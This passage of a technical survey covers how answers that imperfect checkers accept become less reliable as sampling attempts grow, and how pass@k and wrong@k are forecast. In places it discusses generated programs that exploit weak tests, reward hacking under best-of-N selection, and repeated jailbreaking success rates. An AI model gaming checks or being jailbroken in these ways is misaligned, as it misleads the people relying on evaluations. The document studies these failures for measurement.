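w/s = f(1 − p) / [p + f(1 − p)]

Suppose the weaker model is correct on 10% of attempts and the stronger one on 85%. With the values of f above, 12% of the weaker model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the stronger model's. The stronger model's wrong programs pass far more often, probably because many of them are nearly correct, but it writes so few wrong programs that its wrong share is still lower.

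The HumanEval and MBPP figures come from a reanalysis of the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released. The new data come from CodeContests, where *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* describes running 80,403 programs against both the public tests and the full test set. The three models there ranked in the same order. No wrong programs passed the public tests on most CodeContests tasks, but many did on a few tasks.

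A stricter checker lowers the share of wrong programs among those it accepts but also rejects more correct ones, so the best level of strictness depends on k. In one paper's experiment, a language model estimated how likely each patch from a coding agent was to resolve an issue in SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, requiring an estimate of at least 0.5 reduced the proportion of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected correct patch had no replacement. The paper's planning method therefore used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

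Asking several judges about the same answer doesn't always help, because they may share a blind spot. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Replacing a single call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of correct answers by 1.026. The wrong share in the limit rises when the factor for wrong answers is larger, so it rose here. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%.

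### Human judgements of late answers

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether answers accepted after more attempts are less reliable, though they used mathematical answers instead of programs. They had the model Qwen3-8B answer each problem up to eight times, and a checker accepted a response if its final answer matched a reference. They grouped the problems by the number of attempts needed to get an accepted response. Three mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 randomly chosen accepted responses from each group, without knowing which group a response came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each.

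| Judge | Accepted within 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% wrong | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 responses per group, the rise from 28% to 49% has a 95% interval of about 8 to 34 percentage points, so it is larger than chance would explain. The rise from 28% to 35% could be due to chance alone. The three judges' estimates of the share of wrong programs differ widely, but all of them show an increase.

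"Wrong" is broader here than it is for programs. The checker had already matched the final answers, so most of the rejected responses presumably reached the right answer through unsound reasoning, which the study counts as a false positive. The first group also excludes problems on which both attempts passed, because the study needed one accepted and one rejected response per problem. The wrong share among all answers accepted within two attempts is therefore probably below 28%.

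Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected wrong share must rise under simple assumptions. The checker accepts every correct answer and a fixed fraction f of wrong ones, and the generator's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the checker accepts exactly one answer in N attempts, their integrals work out to

expected wrong share = Nf / (1 + Nf)

With f = 0.05, this is 9% for N = 2, 33% for N = 10 and 50% for N = 20. The formula also applies to a program first accepted on attempt N. It probably understates the problem on benchmarks with many very hard tasks, because few success rates in a uniform distribution are near zero.

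In another experiment, they replaced the reference answer with 0 for 20% of the training problems, so that the checker would reward a wrong answer, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the responses that passed. The model produced a response that matched the false reference for 4.3% of the altered problems with two attempts per problem, and for 28.1% with sixteen. If w were the same for every altered problem, the formula for wrong@k would predict about 30% at sixteen attempts from the figure at two.

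Sampling sixteen attempts still produced a better model than sampling two. After four rounds of training on the corrupted data, accuracy was 19.1% with sixteen attempts and 12.7% with two. Sixteen attempts also supplied about four times as many training examples, which may have outweighed the additional errors.

### When the share stays flat or falls

The wrong share doesn't have to rise with k. Among newly accepted programs, it rises from one attempt to the next exactly when w/s and s are negatively correlated across tasks, with each task weighted by its chance of a first acceptance on the current attempt. This means that tasks needing more attempts must tend to have a higher w/s.

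The share stays flat if w/s is the same on every task. For a checker that accepts every correct program, this requires f to be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that an attempt is correct. In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, the tests would have to accept wrong programs 45 times as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. Some checkers are more lenient on easy tasks, including the language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified. If this tendency is mild, it slows the rise in the share but doesn't stop it.

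The share falls if exploits are easy to find and correct programs are hard to find. Suppose half of all attempts at one task exploit a careless specification and none are correct (a = 0, w = 0.5), while on another task the checker is sound but the generator rarely succeeds (a = 0.01, w = 0). The wrong share of submissions is 98% at k = 1, 61% at k = 100 and 50% at k = 1,000. A benchmark with a few badly broken checkers can therefore look worse in a small search than in a large one, even though the number of wrong submissions never falls as k grows.

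### Choosing the highest-scoring program

Many users don't submit the first accepted program. They collect all the accepted ones and choose by a score, such as running speed or the output of a reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers. In that case the wrong share can change with k even on one task. For the earlier example with a = 0.02 and w = 0.002, the probability of submitting a wrong program depends on how the score ranks the exploits:

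| Attempts k | Exploits always score highest | Score carries no information | Correct programs always score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 18% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 9.1% | about 0 |

If exploits always beat correct programs, as the empty-list program does on speed, one exploit among the k attempts makes the submission wrong, so the risk equals wrong@k. If correct programs always win, the submission is wrong only when the checker accepts an exploit and no correct program, which has probability (1 − a)^k − (1 − s)^k.

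In practice, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this case. The submitted answer is correct if the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. As the number of attempts grows, both maxima move into the upper tails of their distributions, so accuracy on a problem can tend to 1 or 0, depending on which tail extends further, or to a value in between if the tails are balanced.

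At the start of the curve, going from one attempt to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Accuracy can rise or fall at first and then approach a limit of 0 or 1, which gives four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a fall followed by a rise, and a rise followed by a fall, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking.

With normally distributed scores, the highest of n is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point:

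n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it is about 270,000. Small errors in the estimated spread of the scores can thus move the predicted turning point by orders of magnitude.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had released. The data cover 2,878 problem-generator pairs, mostly in mathematics but with some in programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows. Accuracy did decline in some settings, but in others it levelled off or kept improving slowly.

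The limit is exactly 0 or 1 only if one tail completely dominates the other. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that when scores are grouped into bins, accuracy tends to the fraction of correct answers in the highest bin the generator can reach. That fraction can be above or below a/s, the limit for picking at random among accepted answers. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak judges, gave 86–93% accuracy, versus about 81% for choosing among the answers that judges accepted. On GPQA, the highest Weaver score gave only about 43%, while picking at random among the answers that a single judge call accepted gave 46–49%.

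## Can results at many attempts be forecast from few?

An analyst with n attempts per task can forecast pass@k for k larger than n only by making an assumption about how success rates vary across tasks. In one set of tests, forecasts made from 32 attempts per task missed pass@k at more than 8,000 attempts by about three percentage points on average. None of the studies described below tested a forecast of wrong@k. When an analyst has seen only a handful of exploits, such a forecast depends mostly on the assumption about how rates vary.

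### Ten thousand attempts per task

Researchers can check forecasts of pass@k against a data set that Brown and colleagues released. It contains 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems from GSM8K (school maths), 128 from MATH (competition maths), 130 formal theorems from miniF2F and 140 programming problems from CodeContests. Two Llama 3 models attempted all four sets, and smaller models from the Gemma and Pythia families attempted some of them. With more attempts, the models solved many tasks that they had failed in the first few. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

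Brown and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b)

With a and b both negative, the curve rises towards 1, and −log(pass@k) follows a power law in k. Once pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is nearly the same as the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, so the failure rate does too. The curve matched most models and tasks well, but not Llama 3 8B Instruct on miniF2F. It could not be fitted to the Pythia models on CodeContests, because none of them solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

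These fits used points from the whole range up to 10,000 attempts, so a close match shows that the formula can describe the curve, but not that the first hundred attempts would have been enough to predict the rest.

### How exponential curves average to a power law

On a single task, the failure rate over k attempts falls exponentially, as (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt passes. A power law falls much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how the average of many exponential curves could be a power law. They first confirmed that each task improves exponentially, using the Pythia results on MATH and a second data set of repeated attempts to make AI models comply with harmful requests ("jailbreaking").

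After many attempts, the average failure rate depends mostly on the tasks with very low success rates. If p is a task's success rate per attempt, a task with p = 0.01 is almost certainly solved within 1,000 attempts, while one with p = 0.0001 still has a 90% chance of being unsolved. The average failure rate after k attempts is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/k, so does the failure rate.

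Schaeffer and colleagues prove this in both directions. If the density of success rates near zero is C·p^(b−1), then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b requires a density of that form. The number of tasks near zero thus determines how pass@k behaves at large k, and the easy tasks hardly matter.

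Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, as its jailbreaking failure rate fell faster than any power law. This fits the theory, because every harmful request succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so no group of near-impossible requests slowed the decline in the average.

Ignoring the differences between tasks makes forecasts far too optimistic. On average, Llama 3 8B Instruct solves a MATH problem on 27% of attempts. If every problem had that success rate, pass@10 would be 96%, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that it is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

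Under a power law, each further halving of the failure rate also takes more extra attempts than the last. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving a failure rate that decays exponentially takes a fixed number of extra attempts, whereas halving one that follows a power law with exponent α multiplies the number of attempts by 2^(1/α). That factor is 4 for α = 0.5 and 32 for α = 0.2.

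### The beta-binomial forecast

If the spread of success rates determines the pass@k curve, an analyst can estimate the spread and calculate the curve from it. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used an early version of this idea, deriving pass@k from a mixture of easy and difficult problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues turned this idea into a practical method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025).

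They assume that the tasks' success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). A small α puts many tasks near zero. Given p, the number of passes on a task is binomial. Averaging over p gives the probability of seeing c passes in n attempts:

P(c passes in n) = C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood, and the fit consists of finding the α and β that make it largest. A task with no passes needs no special treatment, and n can differ between tasks.

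To get the forecast, average (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution:

expected failure rate after k attempts = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

For large k this is approximately [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·k^(−α), a power law with exponent α, as Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem requires.

Suppose the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = 5, so the average success rate, α/(α + β), is 9.1%. The failure rate (1 − pass@k) falls from 0.213 at k = 100 to 0.0218 at k = 10,000, so pass@k rises from 0.787 to 0.978. A hundred times as many attempts reduce the failure rate only about tenfold. If every task had a success rate of 9.1%, the failure rate would already be below 0.0001 at k = 100.

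```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import minimize
from scipy.special import betaln

def fit(n, c):
    """n and c: attempts and passes for each task."""
    n, c = np.asarray(n), np.asarray(c)
    def loss(x):
        a, b = np.exp(x)
        return -np.sum(betaln(c + a, n - c + b) - betaln(a, b))
    return np.exp(minimize(loss, [0.0, 1.0], method="Nelder-Mead").x)

def forecast(a, b, k):
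    """Expected pass@k for fitted a and b."""
    return -np.expm1(betaln(a, b + k) - betaln(a, b))
```

The code leaves out C(n, c), which doesn't depend on α or β.

### Is it better than fitting a curve?

Kazdan and colleagues have four objections to estimating pass@k at every k up to n and extending a fitted line:

- The estimates aren't independent. On any task with both passes and failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others, so a hundred points on the curve contain much less information than a hundred separate measurements.
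- Their precision varies enormously, while ordinary regression treats them as equally precise. For a task with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 0.01 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@100.
- Some data sets may not follow a power law.
- Even if the curve becomes a power law eventually, a faster-falling term can dominate at small k. The regression then finds the wrong exponent.

They tested their method on results for 100 to 200 tasks each from CodeContests, MATH and a jailbreaking data set, with three to six models per set. They gave each forecasting method typically between one and a hundred attempts per task, and compared its forecasts for k between 10 and 1,000 with pass@k calculated from all 10,000 attempts. The beta-binomial forecasts, with extra attempts for hard tasks, came closest to the true values across models and data sets. For some models their mean squared error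 was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

Another method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the observed success rates into bins and fits a scaled beta distribution to them. They designed it to estimate the exponent of the power law, and Kazdan and colleagues extended it to forecast pass@k. Its forecasts were consistently too low at large k.

The comparison with curve fitting is less conclusive. As printed, the regression that Kazdan and colleagues tested makes pass@k itself proportional to a power of k. That curve has no upper limit, and it often forecast pass rates above 1, which they reduced to 1. Brown and colleagues' curve can't exceed 1, so this failure isn't evidence against it.

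*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested that curve against a beta-binomial fit on MATH and CodeContests. With 32 attempts at every task and forecasts up to k = 8,192, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the power law and 3.3 for the beta-binomial model. The two papers' results are compatible because they used different curves and different amounts of data. Kazdan and colleagues suggest that power-law fitting might work better when more attempts are available. Either method is adequate for forecasting pass@k from dozens of attempts per task, but the beta-binomial model is safer with only a few because it makes proper use of tasks with no passes.

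Both tests used 10,000 attempts per task, which is too few to measure a success rate much below 0.0001. They therefore can't show whether a forecast for k = 1,000,000 would be right.

### Giving hard tasks more attempts

Since tasks near zero determine pass@k at large k, attempts at easy tasks are mostly wasted. Someone who wants pass@1,000 gains almost nothing from learning whether a task's success rate is 0.25 or 0.75. Kazdan and colleagues therefore choose each attempt as follows:

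1. Find the tasks with the fewest passes so far.
2. Among these, keep the ones with the fewest attempts.
3. Pick one of them at random and make one attempt.

An easy task soon passes and then gets no more attempts until the others catch up. In effect, sampling stops when a task passes, which makes the simple rate c/n too high on average. The beta-binomial fit avoids this bias because the rule for choosing the next task depends only on past results and so doesn't change which α and β maximize the likelihood.

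For a simpler estimator, they calculate the best allocation when the success rates are known. The number of attempts at a task should be proportional to

√[p(1 − p)^(2k−1)]

which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, a task with p = 0.0005 should get about 29 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.005. That the same allocation is good for the beta-binomial forecast is a conjecture.

In a simulation with 64 tasks, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 256 attempts in total, the beta-binomial model's typical error in pass@1,000 was 0.4 percentage points with equal allocation and 0.2 with the adaptive scheme. The method with bins had typical errors of 17 points with equal allocation and 5 with the adaptive scheme. The simulation favours the beta-binomial model because an even spread is itself a beta distribution, Beta(1, 1). The adaptive scheme helps most when a few tasks are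 hard and many are easy. When most tasks are hard, it spreads attempts almost equally and gains little. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the benefit of the allocation from that of the fit.

If some tasks can never pass, the scheme gives them all the remaining attempts once every solvable task has passed once, because they always have the fewest passes. Those attempts still help to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. In another simulation, half the tasks had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0. With equal allocation, the forecast of pass@1,000 was too high and improved slowly as the budget grew, while the adaptive scheme's forecast quickly approached the true value of one half.

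### Tasks that never pass

Under a beta distribution, every task has some chance of passing, so pass@k always approaches 1. Real benchmarks may contain tasks that no attempt will ever pass. A zero-inflated model allows for them by setting p = 0 for a share π of tasks and using a beta distribution for the rest:

pass@k = (1 − π)·[1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)]

The forecast then levels off at 1 − π. In the likelihood, a task with no passes can come from either group, while a task with at least one pass must come from the beta distribution.

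The table compares the earlier example, Beta(0.5, 5), with a model in which 10% of tasks have p = 0 and the others follow Beta(0.74, 6.59). Both models have the same average success rate and the same expected share of tasks with no passes in 100 attempts.

| Attempts k | pass@k, beta only | pass@k, 10% of tasks at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.432 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
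| 1,000 | 0.931 | 0.879 |
| 10,000 | 0.978 | 0.896 |

Up to k = 100 the two curves never differ by more than about two percentage points, but at k = 10,000 the failure rate is 2% in the beta model and 10% in the zero-inflated one. If a task has no passes in its first 100 attempts, the chance of at least one pass in the next 10,000 is 90% under the beta model and 51% under the zero-inflated one. With 100 tasks and 100 attempts at each, the likelihood ratio in favour of the correct model would typically be only about two. More tasks would help to separate these two models. However, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n attempts per task don't in general determine pass@k for k > n, even with unlimited tasks.

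Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues studied both kinds of model on CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (ICML 2026). In their hierarchical priors, each task has its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution that is estimated from the data. They found the separate mass at zero particularly informative where many tasks had success rates near zero. They also used the fitted beta model to indicate whether further sampling is likely to help, but cautioned that the indicator's reliability depends on the fit.

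*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that forecasts were less accurate when they left out impossible tasks. It treated 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as 175 attempts at each of its 500 issues, 26 of which no system resolved. From a random sample of 4 to 32 systems, it forecast the share of issues that at least one system in a larger group would resolve. The average error was 3.8 percentage points with a beta distribution and 2.2 with a flexible distribution that could give some tasks a success probability of exactly zero. A power law did about as well, at 1.9 points, but overestimated the result for the largest groups in every configuration. When the sample consisted of the oldest systems, forecasts from small samples were far too low with every method, because the later systems were much stronger.

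A task can also have a pass rate of zero because the checker is faulty. The only GSM8K problem that Llama 3 70B Instruct failed on all 10,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer. The weaker 8B model sometimes gave that wrong answer, and the checker accepted it. A forecast of pass@k counts such an answer as a success.

### Forecasts with an imperfect checker

With an imperfect checker, the chance of submitting a correct program levels off as k grows, but a power law fitted to early results keeps rising.

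*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* addresses this by modelling the checker as well as the generator. It uses a small set of attempts with known correctness to estimate how success rates and the checker's false positive rates vary across tasks, and how often the checker accepts correct programs. In the simplest version, success rates and false positive rates each have a beta distribution. The paper then uses its formula for the probability of a correct submission to extrapolate to larger k. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, over all k beyond the initial attempts.

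| Data and checker | Largest k | Checker model | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated checker | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, language model judge with a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, highest score from the same judge | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

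The checker model has a large advantage when wrong programs often pass, as with the simulated checker, which accepted 10% of them on average. With real tests, the advantage is only about half a point. The model is at a disadvantage when the user submits the highest-scoring program, because the result depends on the extreme upper end of the score distribution, which is hard to estimate from a few attempts.

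The table makes the checker model look slightly better than it is, because each row uses the variant judged best justified for it. One variant uses the same false positive rates for easy and hard tasks, and the other lets them depend on difficulty. When a program chose between them, the errors in the three middle rows were 2.4, 1.7 and 3.5 points, still below those of the power law.

### Forecasting wrong@k

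The same model can forecast wrong@k if it is fitted with c as the number of accepted but wrong programs on each task. The forecast is 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), multiplied by (1 − π) if a share π of checkers can't be exploited.

The claims here about forecasting wrong@k are derived from these formulas, and the studies above didn't test them. Those studies tested three related quantities: pass@k, the success rate of repeated jailbreaking, and the probability that a submitted program is correct. Jailbreaking is the most similar to wrong@k, since it is also an unwanted event that becomes likelier with more attempts. The checker model uses the most similar method, because it fits a distribution to false positive rates, but an error in the number of exploits may barely affect its forecast of correct submissions. The HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues released would allow a direct test,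 since they include up to 1,000 attempts per task and verdicts from a larger test suite.

Forecasting exploits differs from forecasting pass@k mainly in having less data. A benchmark usually supplies hundreds of passes on dozens of tasks, enough to estimate how success rates vary. An audit may find only a few exploits. Suppose one makes 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks and finds three exploits, each on a different task. The table shows three models that all have an average w of 0.0003, the observed rate.

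| Assumed exploit rates | Likelihood relative to the best fit | wrong@100 | wrong@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.0003 on every task | 1 | 3.0% | 95% |
| w follows Beta(0.03, 100) | 0.3 | 2.1% | 13% |
| w = 0 on 90% of tasks and 0.003 on the rest | 0.6 | 2.6% | 10% |

All three models fit the data well, and their values of wrong@100 are within a percentage point of each other. But for a search with 10,000 attempts per task, including the separate mass at zero reduces the forecast share of tasks that produce an exploit from 95% to about 10%, and it barely lowers the likelihood.

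In this example, the beta-binomial fit gives the most alarming forecast. Whenever no task has more than one exploit, the likelihood keeps increasing as α and β grow together and the modelled tasks become more alike. The code above would then return very large, arbitrary values for both parameters. An analyst who reported only the best fit would forecast 95%, although the data barely support that over 10%.

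If all three exploits had come from one task, the best fit would be roughly α = 0.0055 and β = 18, and the forecast of wrong@10,000 would be about 3%. The data would then be more than a thousand times less likely under equal rates on every task than under this fit. So two samples with the same number of exploits can give forecasts of 95% and 3%, depending on how the exploits are spread across tasks. One mistaken verdict from the judge could also change the forecast substantially.

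A mass at zero is easier to justify for exploits than for passes. With a complete specification, such as the one for sorting, and a sound proof checker, w is exactly 0. On most CodeContests tasks, none of the wrong programs passed the public tests. But three exploits give very little evidence about what share of checkers is sound. An analyst could instead inspect a random sample of the specifications and use the result to set a range for π.

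Adaptive allocation would help less for wrong@k than for pass@k, because nearly every task has no exploits and the scheme would spread the attempts almost equally. Someone would also have to judge each accepted program before the scheme could choose the next task. If an auditor examines only a random tenth of the accepted programs, the chance of finding an exploit on any attempt is w/10. Forecasting wrong@10,000 from those findings is then like forecasting 100,000 attempts with a full audit of a generator whose exploits are ten times rarer.

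With so few exploits, a single forecast of wrong@k is misleading. Reporting the forecasts from every model that fits the data about equally well is more informative. In the first example, these forecasts range from 10% to 95%. Methods from extreme-value theory, which model only the riskiest queries, also require an assumption about the tail, though a different one.

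## What can a fixed number of attempts per task not determine?

Suppose an analyst makes one attempt at each of many randomly chosen tasks, and half the attempts pass. Every task may have a success rate of p = 0.5, or the generator may always solve half the tasks (p = 1) and never solve the others (p = 0). Pass@2 is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. But in both cases each new task gives a pass with probability one half, so the data follow the same distribution, and sampling more tasks with one attempt each wouldn't help to tell the cases apart.

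A second attempt at each task would help distinguish a model that solves every task half the time from one that always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. If every task has a success probability of p = 0.5, the two attempts give different results on half the tasks on average. If every task has p = 0 or p = 1, they always agree. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses the same comparison for majority voting, where someone asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Two calls per question can often show whether voting would improve accuracy, which one call can't.

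With two attempts per task, the same problem appears at k = 3. Suppose a third of the tasks in one population are impossible and the rest have p = 0.75, while a third of the tasks in another always pass and the rest have p = 0.25. In both populations, two attempts at a random task give two passes with probability 3/8, one pass with probability 1/4 and none with probability 3/8.

| Attempts k | pass@k, a third of tasks impossible | pass@k, a third of tasks always pass |
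|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.962 |

### Why the information stops at k = n

Any estimate based on n attempts at a task assigns some value t(c) to each possible number of passes c. Its average over repeated samples is

Σ t(c) · C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c), for c from 0 to n

The average of t(c) is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whatever values t(c) takes. Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k. Two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many points, so when k is greater than n, the average can't equal pass@k at every p, and no unbiased estimator exists. Using the order of the attempts or stopping early on some tasks doesn't help, because a sequence of x passes and y failures has probability p^x (1 − p)^y, a polynomial of degree x + y, which is at most n.

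*V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring how well a classifier's stated probabilities match reality, gives a short proof and credits the result to Halmos (1946). The proof also covers the converse, that every polynomial of degree up to n has an unbiased estimator.

Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove the limit. The probability that a random task passes c of its n attempts is the average of a degree-n polynomial in p, the task's success rate. It therefore depends only on the first n moments of the success rates, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. When k is larger than n, pass@k also depends on the later moments, up to the average of p^k. More tasks make the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but they give no information about later moments beyond the restrictions that the first n impose.

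Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, trace this limit to work by Teicher in 1963. By the end of that decade, psychologists were using the same binomial mixture model for test scores, with people in place of tasks and questions in place of attempts.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a lower bound on the error in estimating the whole distribution of success rates from a fixed number of attempts per task. The error is how far the estimated success rates would have to move, on average, to match the true ones. With t attempts per task, every method has an expected error above 1/(4t) for some distribution of success rates, however many tasks there are. For 100 attempts per task, the bound is 0.0025, which is larger than the exploit rate of 0.002 in many of the examples above.

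### The theorem and its exception

In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Pranav Singh and Prashant Singh state a theorem about which values of pass@k can be determined when every task gets the same number of attempts, n. They assume that tasks come at random from a population, that attempts at a task are independent and share one success rate, and that the analyst uses only the overall distribution of pass counts. With unlimited tasks, this distribution determines pass@k for every k up to n. For every larger k, two populations can have the same distribution of pass counts but different values of pass@k.

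Some count distributions are exceptions because only one population can produce them. If two attempts at the same task always agree, every success rate must be 0 or 1, which determines pass@k for all k. More generally, n attempts per task are enough if the tasks have at most n/2 different success rates. Let p₁, p₂, … be those rates. The product (p − p₁)²(p − p₂)²… has degree at most n, so the counts determine its average, which is zero. Any population that included another success rate would have a positive average. An analyst can't confirm such an exception from a finite sample because it requires some average to be exactly zero.

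Singh and Singh also construct pairs of populations that agree on every success count for n = 64 but diverge at larger k. In one pair, the first population has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its failure rate, 1 − pass@k, is 1/(k + 1). The second has finitely many success rates, which they choose by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, so that the first 64 moments match. Since its smallest success rate is above zero, its failure rate eventually falls exponentially. If the second population has 33 different rates, the minimum for this method, the smallest is about 0.0013. The two failure rates are then within 10% of each other at k = 1,000, but at k = 10,000 the first is about 12,000 times the second.

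In another pair of populations, 64 attempts per task give the same counts, but the failure rate eventually falls as 1/k² in one and as 1/k in the other. A power-law exponent fitted to such counts therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

### How wide the range was on four data sets

Singh and Singh tested how much this matters in practice on the public data set with 10,000 attempts per task. They treated each task's pass frequency as its exact success rate and calculated the distribution of pass counts that an evaluation with n attempts per task would give. Then they found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 among all populations that would produce that distribution.

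| Problems and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Range from n = 16 | Range from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts per task, the ends of the range differ by a factor of about 2,600 for the larger model on MATH and 1.5 on CodeContests. With 64 attempts, they never differ by more than 4%.

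The ranges assume unlimited tasks, so a real evaluation would leave more uncertainty. On GSM8K, for example, the model's success rate was 0.0013 on one of the 127 problems and above 0.2 on all the others. In theory, 64 attempts per task separate this problem from the rest so cleanly that the range has almost no width, but getting a range that narrow would require knowing the proportion of tasks with each number of successes to dozens of decimal places. In a single evaluation, the model would have a 92% chance of failing all 64 attempts at the hard problem, and the analyst then couldn't tell whether the problem was hard or impossible. If it were impossible, the failure rate at k = 1,000 would be 0.79% instead of 0.21%.

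The easy tasks also affect the width of the range. In a synthetic benchmark of 128 tasks, Singh and Singh kept the nine hard tasks fixed and varied only the others. With n = 16, the upper limit on the failure rate was about twice the lower limit when the easy tasks' success rates lay between 0.45 and 0.6, and about 27 times when they ranged from 0.2 to 0.825. The hard tasks alone therefore don't show how uncertain an extrapolation is.

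They also fitted the beta-binomial model to the counts for n = 64, after slightly adjusting the success rates so that none was exactly zero. On GSM8K, the model forecast a failure rate of 0.001% at k = 1,000. The 95% interval based on all 10,000 attempts ran from 0.09% to 0.38%, so even the bottom of the interval was more than 85 times the forecast. A beta distribution that fits 126 easy problems assigns almost no probability to a single very hard one. On the other three data sets, the forecast failure rate was 6% to 43% too high.

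The GSM8K error is only 0.2 percentage points of pass@1,000. That is small enough to ignore when estimating how many problems the model will solve, but it matters when estimating how often all thousand attempts will fail.

### How far beyond n the ambiguity stays small

If two populations have the same counts from n attempts per task, they have the same average for every polynomial in p of degree up to n. If one such polynomial stays within E of (1 − p)^k for every p from 0 to 1, the two failure rates at k can differ by at most 2E. A larger n allows polynomials of higher degree, which can make E smaller, and this explains the improvement from 16 to 64 attempts.

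The high powers of a number between 0 and 1 look so similar that a polynomial of much lower degree can imitate them closely. Saibaba (2021), in *Approximating monomials using Chebyshev polynomials*, shows that a polynomial of degree d can match x^m between −1 and 1 to within 2·exp(−d²/(2m)). Setting x² = 1 − p turns (1 − p)^k into x^(2k) and a polynomial of degree n in p into one of degree 2n in x. With m = 2k and d = 2n, the bound on E becomes 2·exp(−n²/k), so

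largest possible difference in pass@k ≤ 4·exp(−n²/k)

For k = 1,000, this bound is 0.02 percentage points with n = 100 and 6.7 points with n = 64. With n = 16 it exceeds 100 points, so it excludes nothing. As a rough rule, the ambiguity is negligible while k is well below n² and can be large once k reaches n². The theorem therefore limits modest extrapolation less than it first appears to, at least when errors are measured in percentage points.

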